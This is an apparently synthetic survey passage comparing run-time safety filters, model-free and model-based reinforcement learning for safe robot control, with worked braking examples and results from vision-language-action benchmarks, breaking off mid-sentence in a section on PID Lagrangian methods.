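# Safe robot control by run-time filtering, model-free reinforcement learning or model-based reinforcement learning

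## What it means for a robot policy to be safe, and where each method acts

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot observes into its next action. Engineers wrote this function by hand for older factory machines, but in most current research it is a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. No one can tell by inspecting the network's weights whether the robot will swing an arm into a glass or someone's hand. Researchers have three main ways to prevent such harm. They can correct the policy's actions while the robot runs, train the policy through trials to avoid harm, or do that training inside a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. The people who work on these methods often mean different things by "safe", so comparing the three takes some care.

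### A policy and its task

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In one of its tasks, a robot arm has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate while an everyday object, such as a milk carton, stands near the bowl or in the arm's path.

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is everything that affects what happens next, here the angles of the arm's joints, the positions of the bowl and carton, and how fast each is moving. An action is what the policy sends to the robot at one control step, here seven numbers (three to shift the gripper, three to turn it, one to open or close it). The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and here it describes the physics of the arm, bowl and carton. The reward is 1 when the bowl is on the plate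 and 0 otherwise. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ and γ is a little below 1.

A real robot has to act on camera images because it cannot observe the state directly. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy for this situation. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a VLA as a probability distribution over the next action, given the camera images so far, optional joint readings, and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Many VLAs output a short run of actions at once. In *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training VLAs to avoid collisions, the policy commits to eight control steps at a time. At 20 steps per second, the rate in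 Hu and colleagues' simulations, the robot moves for 0.4 seconds between observations.

Most VLAs learn by imitation. Training maximizes the probability of the demonstrators' actions, and this objective has no term for collisions. The reward in the MDP above has no such term either, so a policy that sweeps the carton off the table on its way to the plate still earns the full reward.

### Two definitions of safety

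The usual repair in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward) is a second signal, a safety cost c, with a budget d for its total. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the policy must

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over all the ways an episode could go.

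The other definition starts from a failure set F, the states that the robot must never reach, such as any state in which the gripper touches the carton. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, keep the same reward but replace the budget with

Pr[ sₜ ∉ F for every t ≥ 0 ] = 1

so that the probability of ever entering the failure set is zero.

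Suppose the cost function is 1 for a crash, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, and discounting is negligible. With a budget of 0.02 crashes per episode, a policy that crashes 200 times in 10,000 episodes meets the constraint, so it is safe by the first definition, but it is unsafe by the second. At that rate, a robot doing 50 tasks a day would crash about once a day, and its chance of finishing a given day without a crash would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

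A CMDP constrains only the average cost, so 98 harmless episodes can offset two bad ones, however bad, unless the designer has assigned worse accidents a higher cost. The designer's choice of c also determines what the budget limits. If c counts time steps in contact instead of crashes, a gripper that leans on the carton for 20 steps uses as much of the budget as 20 brief touches.

The definitions coincide in one case. When costs are never negative and the budget is zero, the average cost can stay within budget only if crashes have probability zero, as the second definition requires. Oh and colleagues treat this as a limiting case of the CMDP. The opposite limit is the ordinary MDP, which has an infinite budget.

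Their objection to budgets is that rare catastrophic failures remain possible on individual runs. The case for budgets is mostly practical. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) classes CMDPs as a relaxed form of safety, and points out that strict constraints can be impossible to satisfy, or can make a robot far too cautious, when disturbances are uncertain. One can also test whether a robot stays within a budget by running it and counting failures. No number of trials can confirm that a robot meets the second definition. Ten thousand episodes without a crash rule out, at 95% confidence, only crash rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. A claim that a robot will never fail therefore needs a proof, and that proof depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

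Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue in *The Safety Filter* that a guarantee always comes with stated operating conditions and covers a specified class of failures within them. This is their reply to engineers who complain that the definition makes "never" an impossible standard. They also distinguish two strengths of guarantee. A robust one excludes failure under every disturbance up to some bound, while a probabilistic one keeps the chance of ever failing below a chosen figure. They would accept the probabilistic kind for a robot vacuum cleaner but not so readily for a car, where the rare events are the ones that kill people. That seems right, and it suggests that the choice of definition should depend on how much harm the robot can do. A small budget looks reasonable when only a bowl and a milk carton are at risk, but it is much harder to defend for an arm that works beside a person.

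### When it is already too late

To stay out of the failure set, a robot must do more than check whether it is in the set now. Suppose a wheeled robot is driving straight at a wall at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Its state is its distance x to the wall and its speed v, and it has failed if x drops below zero. Stopping from speed v with braking deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m.

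At 0.9 m from the wall, the robot has not touched anything, but it will hit the wall whatever the policy does next. Even with the brakes fully on, it reaches the wall about 0.7 seconds later at 0.63 m/s.

So the states fall into three groups: those in the failure set, those outside it from which failure is unavoidable, and the safe set, from which some sequence of actions avoids the failure set forever. For the braking robot, the safe set contains the states with x ≥ v²/4. At 0.9 m the highest safe speed is just under 1.9 m/s, so the robot is about 0.1 m/s too fast and will crash whatever it does.

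Hsu and colleagues use "safe set" a little more broadly, for any set of states that lies wholly outside F and is controlled invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some action keeps the next state in the set. A computer cannot check infinitely many future steps, but with this property it can keep the robot safe for ever by checking only the next step each time. If the next state is still in the set, a safe action will exist there as well.

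By this broader definition, safe sets come in different sizes, and small ones are easy to find. All the states with v = 0 form one, since a parked robot stays safe by staying parked. Hsu and colleagues note that such a robot might not satisfy some customers, and they recall prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp because they could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. A designer wants the largest safe set, x ≥ v²/4 in the example, because it leaves the robot the most freedom.

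Its boundary is only as accurate as the physical model used to compute it. If a wet floor limits braking to 1.5 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s takes 1.33 m, and a controller that still uses the old figure will wrongly treat 1.1 m as safe.

One line of algebra gives the safe set for the wheeled robot. Nobody has such a formula for the arm and the bowl, where the state includes the shape and position of a carton that the VLA observes only through images. Much of the difference between the three methods is in how they work without a formula.

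### Where the three methods act

Run-time filtering acts on the policy's actions and leaves the policy itself unchanged. A separate component, the safety filter, checks each action the policy proposes. It passes on actions that keep the robot inside the safe set and replaces the others. A filter for a finite set of states is called a shield. Suppose the braking robot is 1.05 m from the wall and the policy proposes to continue at 2 m/s. After one control step of 0.05 seconds, the robot would be 0.95 m from the wall, outside the safe set, so the filter brakes instead. A perfect filter, as Hsu and colleagues define it, never changes an action that was already safe. Hu and colleagues attached a filter called AEGIS to an existing VLA without retraining it. At each step, AEGIS picks the action closest to the VLA's own that keeps a control barrier function from decreasing too fast. This function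 is positive inside the safe set.

Model-free reinforcement learning acts on the policy, through real or simulated trials. The robot attempts the task many times, and after each batch of attempts the algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward and low cost more likely. It often balances the two with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the cost. SafeVLA, a 2025 method that appears in *SafeDojo* as a baseline, works this way within a CMDP. After training, whatever the policy has learned about avoiding obstacles is in its weights, and nothing checks its actions unless someone adds a filter.

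Schoellig and colleagues call a method model-free only if it constructs no model of the dynamics as part of solving the learning problem, and they note that the trials may take place in a simulator or on a physical robot. Much of this training happens in simulators, which are themselves models, but it still counts as model-free because the learning step does not use the equations of motion. A typical update uses the probability the policy gave each action and a measure of how well the trial went, so the same algorithm could run on hardware unchanged. Learning a value function is also model-free, because a value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a state but does not predict the next state.

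Model-based reinforcement learning, in the main form considered here, also acts on the policy, but trains it on predicted trials. A world model first learns from recorded runs to predict future observations or internal states from the current one and a proposed action. The policy then practises inside this model. In *SafeDojo*, the policy proposes a group of action sequences and a video model predicts the frames that would follow. One network scores those frames for progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step from the model's internal state and the proposed actions. The policy update is then much like the model-free one. Collisions in the predicted video do no physical damage, but the policy learns nothing from a collision that the model fails to predict. Schoellig and colleagues describe another use of such models, searching ahead for the next action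 while the robot runs, which is closer to filtering.

Researchers usually design filters to prevent every failure and the two learning methods to keep failures within a set limit, so they often try to prove different things about them. Testing all three on the same task at least lets researchers count failures the same way for each.

### What to count

The oldest measure is the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. Hu and colleagues let a trial continue after a collision, so a robot can knock the carton over and still succeed at the task. They also report the collision avoidance rate, the share of trials without a collision, whether or not the robot completes the task. If a robot crashes at most once per episode, a collision avoidance rate of 98% means 0.02 crashes per episode, as in the example above. *SafeDojo* adds the safe success rate, the share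 of trials in which the robot completes the task without a collision.

A policy can complete its task and still be unsafe, even when it was fine-tuned only on collision-free demonstrations. *SafeDojo* fine-tuned a VLA this way, then had it put alphabet soup and a box of cream cheese into a basket with an obstacle close by. The policy completed the task in 60% of trials and avoided collisions in 38%, but did both in only 24%. It completed the task but hit the obstacle in 36% of trials, avoided the obstacle but left the task unfinished in 14%, and failed at both in 26%.

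The safe success rate, the share of trials that are both successful and collision-free, has to be counted separately because it can't be calculated from the collision avoidance and task success rates alone. In Hu and colleagues' tests, AEGIS averaged 68.9% collision avoidance and 67.5% task success when it controlled both the position and the rotation of the gripper. Its safe success rate could be anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%, depending on how many of the successful trials were also collision-free.

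A robot that never moves has a perfect collision avoidance rate, at least where nothing else moves into it, but scores zero on the other two measures. *SafeDojo* got the same scores on one task when it added AEGIS to its own base policy. The robot had to put a white mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding to the right of it. With the filter, the arm never hit anything, but it never completed the task either. Without the filter, the same policy completed the task in 38% of trials, and in 36% it did so without a collision. This was the most extreme result among the 16 tasks at that obstacle level, so it is weak evidence about filters in general, but it would have looked like a success if only collisions had been measured. Li and colleagues make the same point about VLAs that refuse every instruction, and want task success reported beside any safety figure.

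The safe success rate scores a trial as zero whether the arm stops short or smashes the carton, so two policies with equal rates can do very different amounts of damage. Evaluations therefore need to report the collision avoidance rate as well. Neither rate measures severity. The labels in *SafeDojo* record only whether contact occurred, so a light brush counts the same as a hard blow.

All three rates describe the finished system. A training violation is an entry into the failure set while the policy, filter or model is still in training, and a policy could reach 100% on every other measure after thousands of them. Where violations happen matters as much as how many there are, since a crash on hardware may destroy the arm, while one in a simulator only wastes computing time. Oh and colleagues kept a filter in place throughout learning and observed no violations in their simulated tests.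 The world model in *SafeDojo* learned from 750 simulated collision trajectories for each group of four tasks.

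## The case for filtering a robot's actions at run time

A safety filter needs no information about the task. To keep the wheeled robot of the last section from hitting a wall, a filter needs the robot's distance from the wall, speed and braking power, and these are the same whether the robot is delivering parcels or mopping the floor. Designers regard this separation of safety from the task as the main advantage of filters, and Hsu and colleagues state it as a mathematical claim. With a perfect filter in place, the best policy trained for the task alone performs exactly as well as the best policy optimized for the task and safety together. This is because a perfect filter blocks only unsafe actions, which no safe policy would use.

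One team can therefore build the filter while another trains the policy, and the second team can replace its policy every month without invalidating the filter. Hu and colleagues add a filter to a VLA instead of retraining it, partly because of the computation that retraining requires.

A filter is also much easier to inspect than a neural network. In the framework of Hsu and colleagues, it consists of a fallback policy (such as full braking), a monitor that tests whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe after a proposed action, and a rule for changing actions that fail the test. By their central theorem, if the fallback passes the test when the robot starts, and the filter never lets through a failing action while the fallback still passes, the robot never enters the failure set. This holds whatever policy proposes the actions, even a badly trained one. To verify the guarantee,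 an engineer has to check the model of the robot, the fallback and the test, but not the policy's weights.

No method that only trains the policy gives a result this strong. But a filter still needs a correct model and a safe set large enough to be useful, and filters differ mainly in how they get that set.

### Working backwards from the failure set

When a robot has a finite number of states, a computer can find the safe set by elimination. Suppose the robot's distance to the wall is a whole number of squares, and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step, the policy can change the speed by at most one, and the robot then moves forward at the new speed. The robot fails if it has to move more squares than remain before the wall.

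A robot one square away at speed 3 moves two squares even if it brakes, so the computer removes that state, along with speeds 2 and 3 at zero squares. It then removes every state from which all actions lead to failure or to a state already removed. Two squares away at speed 3 is one of these, because braking leads to zero squares at speed 2. On a third pass the computer finds no more states to remove, and those that remain are the safe set. The shield is a table of the actions that keep the robot in the safe set. At three squares and speed 3, the only action in the table is to brake.

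In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) set up this calculation as a game in which the environment moves first and the robot responds. The robot wins if it stays out of unsafe states forever, and the shield keeps it in states from which it can win whatever the environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A shield can therefore ban certain states and also enforce rules about sequences, such as the rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the policy's chosen action only when it is unsafe.

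The calculation needs a finite model of the environment. The model can be coarse and omit anything irrelevant to the rules, but it must include every danger that could arise in the real environment. Building such a model is manageable for squares and valves, but harder for a robot arm, which moves through a continuum of positions.

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability extends the backward calculation to continuous states, and also measures how safe each state is. It starts from a margin function g, which is negative inside the failure set and is typically the distance to that set everywhere else. A Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, then gives

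Vₖ(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ minₑ Vₖ₊₁( f(s, a, e) ) },  with Vₙ(s) = g(s)

Here s is the state, a is the robot's action, e is a disturbance such as wind or a worn motor, and f is the model that gives the next state. The computer works backwards from the last time step, n. At each step it chooses the best action against the worst disturbance, and the outer minimum gives the smallest margin along the way. Once further steps no longer change V, the states where V is at least zero make up the largest safe set.

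If the wheeled robot can brake at up to 2 m/s² and there is no disturbance, V = x − v²/4, where x is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. V is the distance that would remain if the robot braked as hard as it could. When the robot is 1.15 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, V is 0.15 m.

Few robots have such a formula, so the usual method is to store V at every point of a grid. With 50 points per dimension and four bytes per point, a six-dimensional grid takes about 62 gigabytes and a seven-dimensional one about 3 terabytes. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables. The arm in Hu and colleagues' physical tests has seven joints, so its joint angles and speeds make 14 dimensions, not counting objects on the table. Neural networks can approximate V in more dimensions, but the guarantee no longer holds automatically.

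### The least correction for the braking robot

The wheeled robot has only two state variables, so a reader can follow a perfect filter by hand. Suppose the robot is 1.15 m from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next control step of 0.1 seconds. After that step, the robot would be 0.945 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s. It would then need 2.1²/4 = 1.10 m to stop, so the filter has to intervene.

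If the robot brakes at a rate b during that step, its next speed is 2 − 0.1b and its next distance is 0.95 + 0.005b. To be in the safe set, it needs

(2 − 0.1b)²/4 ≤ 0.95 + 0.005b

The smallest b that satisfies this is about 0.48 m/s². The robot then ends the step at 0.952 m and 1.95 m/s, on the boundary of the safe set, where only full braking can keep it safe.

The simplest HJ filter switches to the safest action, here full braking, whenever the proposed action fails the test, rather than searching for the smallest correction. If the policy keeps proposing to accelerate, the filter brakes fully for six steps, lets one step of acceleration through at 0.31 m from the wall, and then brakes fully again. Hsu and colleagues warn of this chatter near the boundary and cite it as a reason to design filters that intervene more smoothly.

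### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function (CBF) filter starts to act before the robot reaches the boundary. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind. It has since become the usual choice for vision-language-action models (VLAs).

The barrier function h is smooth, and it is zero on the boundary of the safe set and negative outside. At each control step the filter solves a small optimization problem:

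minimize ½‖a − a_policy‖²  subject to  ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s))

Here a_policy is the proposed action, ḣ is the rate at which h would change under action a, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large, so the constraint lets it fall quickly and rarely matters. On the boundary, h is zero and the constraint does not let it fall at all. For most robots the constraint is linear in the action, so the problem is a quadratic program, and a computer can solve one this small in well under a millisecond.

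*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) proves the underlying theorem that if at every state some available action satisfies the constraint, then any reasonably smooth controller that obeys the constraint keeps the robot in the safe set. It also proves that, for bounded sets and under mild conditions, a suitable α exists if some controller can keep the robot inside the set. So the form of the constraint does not rule out safe sets that another method could use.

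For the wheeled robot, we can use h = x − v²/4. Under an acceleration a toward the wall, ḣ = −v − va/2. Suppose the robot is 1.15 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s. With α(h) = 10h, the constraint becomes a ≤ −0.5, so the filter brakes at 0.5 m/s², which is almost the smallest correction. With α(h) = 5h, it brakes at 1.25 m/s². The second setting is gentler overall because it would have begun slowing a robot coasting at 2 m/s when it was 1.4 m from the wall, rather than 1.2 m. For a 0.1-second control step, the factor in α can be at most 10, since a larger one would let the robot use up more than its entire margin before the next check.

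This h is the HJ value V from above. Hsu and colleagues point out that V is always a valid CBF where it is smooth, but for some robots nobody can compute V, so the designer has to find another h, usually one with a smaller safe set. Finding it is the hard part of building the filter. They call this an open research problem, because the existing methods work for limited classes of robots and scale poorly.

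### Checking that a way out exists

Predictive filters avoid computing the safe set in advance. At each control step, they simulate the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and check whether the manoeuvre ends somewhere safe. For the wheeled robot, the backup is full braking, and a safe end is a stop in front of the wall. When the filter simulates the policy's proposed action, the robot ends up beyond the wall, because it would need 1.10 m to stop and have only 0.945 m. The filter therefore rejects the action and brakes. Braking will work because the filter ran the same check one step earlier.

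That last step makes the guarantee permanent. Each action the filter allows leaves the backup available for the next step, so the robot always has a tested way out. However, the filter can be too cautious. If its backup is poor or it simulates too few steps, it rejects actions that a better driver could recover from. Braking from 2.1 m/s takes 1.05 seconds, so a filter that simulates only ten steps of 0.1 seconds would reject that speed even in an empty hall.

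A more refined version searches for the backup as it runs. It plans a sequence of actions that avoids the failure set and ends in a known safe region, with the first action as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. For the wheeled robot, the correction is again 0.48 m/s². According to Hsu and colleagues, Wabersich and co-authors first proposed such filters for linear systems, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later used a model learned from data, whose uncertainty varies with the state and action. The filter allows for this uncertainty by enlarging the obstacles and shrinking the safe region where the sequence must end.

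The same idea works in a building the robot has never seen, without a map beforehand or a guess about what is around the corner. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot that adds space to its map once its sensors confirm the space is free, and a filter that requires the robot to be able to stop within the mapped free space. As long as nothing else moves, that space can only grow, so a stopping plan that was safe earlier remains safe.

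### When the brakes are weaker than the model

All these filters would have classified the state at 1.15 m and 2 m/s as safe. Suppose, though, that worn brakes can slow the robot at only 1.6 m/s². The robot then needs 2²/(2 × 1.6) = 1.25 m to stop, so it was already 0.10 m too close when the filter did its calculation, and the guarantee was false. If the robot makes the smallest correction, 0.48 m/s², and then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at about 0.87 m/s. Full braking from the start would have reduced the impact speed to 0.57 m/s.

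The proof is correct, but it applies to a robot with better brakes than the wheeled robot's. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modeling errors can push a robot out of its safe set, and they show that a CBF constraint will then drive it back in, because the constraint requires ḣ to be positive whenever h is negative. Even at full braking, the wheeled robot can only hold h constant, so no available action satisfies the constraint once h is negative.

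The better answer is to put the uncertainty into the model. If the disturbance e in the HJ equation includes every braking power from 1.6 to 2 m/s², the computed stopping distance from 2 m/s is 1.25 m, and the filter acts in time for any braking power in that range. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) similarly extends CBF theory to disturbed equations of motion. With the wider range of braking powers, a robot with good brakes has to slow down 0.25 m earlier than it needs to. That seems acceptable for brakes, because an engineer can measure them and put an upper bound on the wear. Bounding the error of a camera-based system locating a milk carton is much harder.

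### Filters on vision-language-action models

Filters on large policies have done very well where the geometry is known in advance. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) tested one on a physical robot that plays air hockey. They fine-tuned Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, on recordings of an expert hitting the puck. They then passed its actions through a safety layer called ATACOM, which maps each proposed action to a motion that satisfies every constraint. The constraints kept the arm from hitting the table, held the end of the arm on the playing surface, and limited the joint angles. The filtered policy violated none of them at any stage of fine-tuning tested, and it scored more often than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered policy violated them heavily, and more so the longer it trained, even though it learned from safe demonstrations.

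ATACOM needs the robot's state, its equations of motion, and constraints written as smooth functions. All of these are available in air hockey, but they would be harder to obtain in a kitchen. Tölle and colleagues admit that writing down every constraint for a particular scene can be demanding.

Hu and colleagues published AEGIS in December 2025 as an attempt to get the constraints from images. It first sends the written instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text. The model's task is to name the one object most likely to get in the arm's way. An object detector draws a box around that object. Depth readings from two cameras turn the pixels in the box into points in space. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the middle, keeps the largest cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.

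A second ellipsoid represents the gripper. To get h, AEGIS places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle. It turns the plane as the arm moves, because the largest such distance is the true gap between the two ellipsoids. A quadratic program with this one constraint then corrects the VLA's movement commands. It takes 0.356 of the 50 milliseconds available per step at 20 steps per second. AEGIS sets α(h) = 10h, which lets the arm close about half of the remaining gap in one step.

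The AEGIS filter raised the average collision avoidance rate of the VLA π0.5 on SafeLIBERO from 17.1% to 68.9% when the policy controlled both position and rotation. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, even though the filter only restricts the policy. Hu and colleagues found that the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up. The paper's abstract gives a larger gain in collision avoidance, 59 percentage points, which matches the tests where the policy could move the gripper but not rotate it. Hu and colleagues also ran the filter on a physical arm, on two tasks with two obstacle layouts each, but they present those results in a video without giving rates.

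Collisions still occurred in 31% of trials because the guarantee applies to two ellipsoids in known positions, which only approximate the robot and the carton. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to perception errors: the vision-language model identified the wrong object, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the filtering of points made it look smaller than it was. The constraint also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something. In addition, AEGIS models the gripper as reaching the commanded velocity immediately, so it allows no stopping distance. That is probably harmless for a slow arm on a tabletop, but the wheeled robot shows how it could cause problems for a fast or heavy one.

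This filter and the one used for air hockey both come with a proof, and their results seem to differ mainly because of how well the constraints describe the scene. Better perception should therefore close much of the gap, reducing the 31% failure rate without any change to the filter. But relying on perception also makes the safety of the whole system depend on neural networks again, since the detector and the vision-language model are as hard to inspect as the VLA.

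### Obstacles that move

The vision-language model in AEGIS is too slow to run at every control step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) points out that filters of this kind identify the obstacle once, at the start of a trial, and cannot respond if it moves. The filter proposed in that paper gets its information about the obstacle from inside the VLA.

A VLA contains many attention heads, which assign a weight to each part of the image when the network computes its next action. Park and colleagues recorded the weights from every head in π0.5 over four trials and found a few heads whose weights fell mostly on the object that the gripper was about to approach. Their filter uses the best of these heads. At each control step, it adds up the head's weights over recent frames, takes the object with the highest density of weight as the target, and treats every other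 object as an obstacle. A small segmentation network, which outlines the objects in an image, updates the position of each ellipsoid. A quadratic program with one constraint per obstacle corrects the action, and if no action satisfies all the constraints, the arm stops.

To SafeLIBERO they added obstacles that each move in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stop. For comparison, they built a stand-in for AEGIS that gets the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The table gives their results averaged over the four groups of tasks.

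| π0.5 with | Collision rate, static obstacles | Safe success rate, static obstacles | Collision rate, moving obstacles | Safe success rate, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| Attention-guided filter | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

A filter that uses an outdated obstacle position is hardly better than no filter. The attention-guided filter does about as well with moving obstacles as with static ones, and with moving obstacles its safe success rate is more than double that of the stand-in. On static scenes it does slightly worse than the stand-in, most clearly on the long tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path, where it collided in 39.5% of trials and the stand-in in 14%. But on static scenes the stand-in had exact positions from the simulator, which no real robot would have.

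Park and colleagues describe their h as a practical margin and do not claim a proof, since it drops one of the conditions that would certify that two ellipsoids are apart. The constraint also ignores the obstacle's own speed, which matters little here because they made the obstacles slower than the arm, but would matter more with a person's hand. The filter takes 49.3 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond step, and the VLA needs about 30 milliseconds more, so the two have to run in parallel.

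When two objects have similar attention weights, the filter treats everything as an obstacle, including the object the robot is supposed to pick up. This is cautious, but the filter still relies on the VLA to identify the target. A weak VLA could scatter its attention weights so widely that the filter keeps the arm away from its target, or treats an obstacle as the target and lets the gripper hit it. Using the policy's own attention makes the filter less independent of the policy, and that independence is what made filters attractive.

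### Monitors that only read the actions

Some run-time checks need no model of the scene. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested a toolkit called SafeContract, which clips actions to a range learned from demonstrations and records patterns in those actions. In simulated trials with three policies, the most useful pattern for telling failed trials from successful ones was how often the commands changed direction. A randomly chosen failed trial had more reversals than a randomly chosen successful one with a probability of 0.79 to 0.93, depending on the policy. For breaches of a speed limit, which Gupta calls the most common check in VLA deployment code, the probability was 0.41 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

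These checks take only 13 microseconds per step. But they predict task failure rather than collisions, so a smooth, confident motion into a wine glass would pass. Gupta computed the patterns over whole trials, so the results do not show how early a warning would come. Gupta states that the toolkit does not guarantee safety and proposes it as one layer among several, alongside a CBF filter.

### Hazards that are hard to write down

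A filter prevents only the failures that someone has specified as constraints. AEGIS and the attention-guided filter correct the six movement commands but not the command that opens and closes the gripper, so a robot can crush a paper cup or drop a glass without violating a constraint. Neither filter can represent hot soup, which becomes dangerous when the bowl tilts.

Some of these hazards can be expressed geometrically once somebody thinks of them. Keeping a cup upright means limiting its tilt, and Tölle and colleagues mention that researchers have used vision-language models to add such rules to an existing set of constraints. Temporal logic can express rules about order and timing. For spills, torn packaging or a stack of plates about to topple, nobody has a formula for h in terms of the robot's state. The designer would have to learn one from examples, which weakens the claim that a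 filter can be checked by hand. This looks like the most serious limit on the method for household robots, but it matters much less for a factory arm whose main hazard is collision.

### Policies that freeze when a filter overrides them

Even a correct filter can stop a robot from doing its job. Suppose a policy steers straight toward a goal on the far side of a long wall. The filter removes the part of the motion that points into the wall, so the robot slides along it until it is directly opposite the goal. There the filter removes all of the motion, and the robot stops. If something nudges it sideways, it slides back to the same spot. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) finds that filters based on control barrier functions can create such resting points. The quadratic program finds the smallest change that makes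 the next action safe, but getting around a wall may require a large change at first.

With VLAs, another cause is that the filter can move the arm to positions that are rare in the training data. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to such a height, where the policy behaved erratically and never got back to its task. This may explain why, on their long tasks, the filter raised collision avoidance from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered task success from 54.3% to 46.3%. It could also explain why the filtered arm never completed the mug task in *SafeDojo*'s rerun of AEGIS.

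The perfect-filter argument at the start of this section does not cover these cases. It compares the best policies that training could find with the filter in place, and a VLA trained without the filter is not one of them. When people are nearby, a filter that assumes the worst about their next moves may also leave the robot no action but to stand still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that relax this assumption using observations of how people behave, but these usually no longer guarantee safety for all time.

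A more promising remedy is to have the policy account for the filter. Hsu and colleagues report that Akametalu and co-authors added the HJ safety value to the reward during training. The policy then triggered the filter less often and learned the task better.

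## The case for training safety into the policy by trial and error

A filter corrects one action at a time, so it can leave a robot stuck behind a long wall. Reinforcement learning scores whole episodes, so it can find the way round. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, each step multiplies that reward by 0.99, and the detour takes 60 steps. At the start, the detour is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, while standing at the wall is worth nothing. After enough attempts, the policy will take the detour. It will also turn before it gets close to the wall, because an early turn makes the path shorter.

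The learning algorithm does not need equations of motion. This is a small advantage for the wheeled robot, whose equations fit on one line, but a large one for a household robot among objects that slide, tip over and break.

The algorithm can also discourage any accident that someone can score afterwards. For example, a simulator that models liquids can check whether there is soup on the table, and a cost of 1 per spill is enough to train on. Spotting an accident is usually much easier than writing down all the states that lead to one.

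Training safety into the policy adds no delay when the policy runs. By contrast, the attention-guided filter in the last section used almost all of each 50-millisecond control step, and Li and colleagues warn that the delay from a safety check can make even a correct decision useless when milliseconds matter.

### Putting a price on accidents

The standard algorithm for a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) enforces the cost budget d by charging the policy for cost. It looks for

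max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of  J_r(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d )

where J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost of policy π. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. If a policy is over budget, the price can rise without limit, so that policy can never be the best one. If it is under budget, the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward counts.

In practice the algorithm alternates between two small updates. After each batch of attempts, it makes an action more likely if its combined advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

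A = ( A_r − λA_c ) / (1 + λ)

Here A_r is the estimated extra reward from taking this action rather than the policy's usual one in the same state, and A_c is the same for cost. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with the price. The algorithm then adjusts the price itself, with a small step size α:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α( J_c − d ) }

Suppose a household robot averages 13.5 safety violations per episode against a limit of 2.32, and the penalty weight λ starts at zero. With α = 0.035, the first update sets λ to 0.035 × (13.5 − 2.32) = 0.39. A shortcut that brushes past a vase, with A_r = 0.5 and A_c = 1, then has a combined advantage of (0.5 − 0.39)/1.39 = 0.08, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to take it, even though the robot is at nearly six times its limit. If the next batch averages 12 violations, λ rises to 0.73, the combined advantage falls to −0.13, and training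 starts to discourage the shortcut.

### A price that arrives late

The multiplier accumulates past violations of the budget, so it lags behind the policy both when rising and when falling. Suppose λ has climbed to 1.5 by the time the robot has learned to avoid the vase, and the cost is now 0.32, which is 2 below the budget. Each update lowers λ by only 0.07, so it takes 15 updates to fall below 0.5, where the shortcut's reward again outweighs its penalty. Until then the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. Then the violations return, and λ can start climbing again.

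Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that control engineers have long known this problem. The standard update is what they call integral control, which responds to the accumulated error and tends to overshoot. Engineers usually add a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its rate of change. The price then becomes

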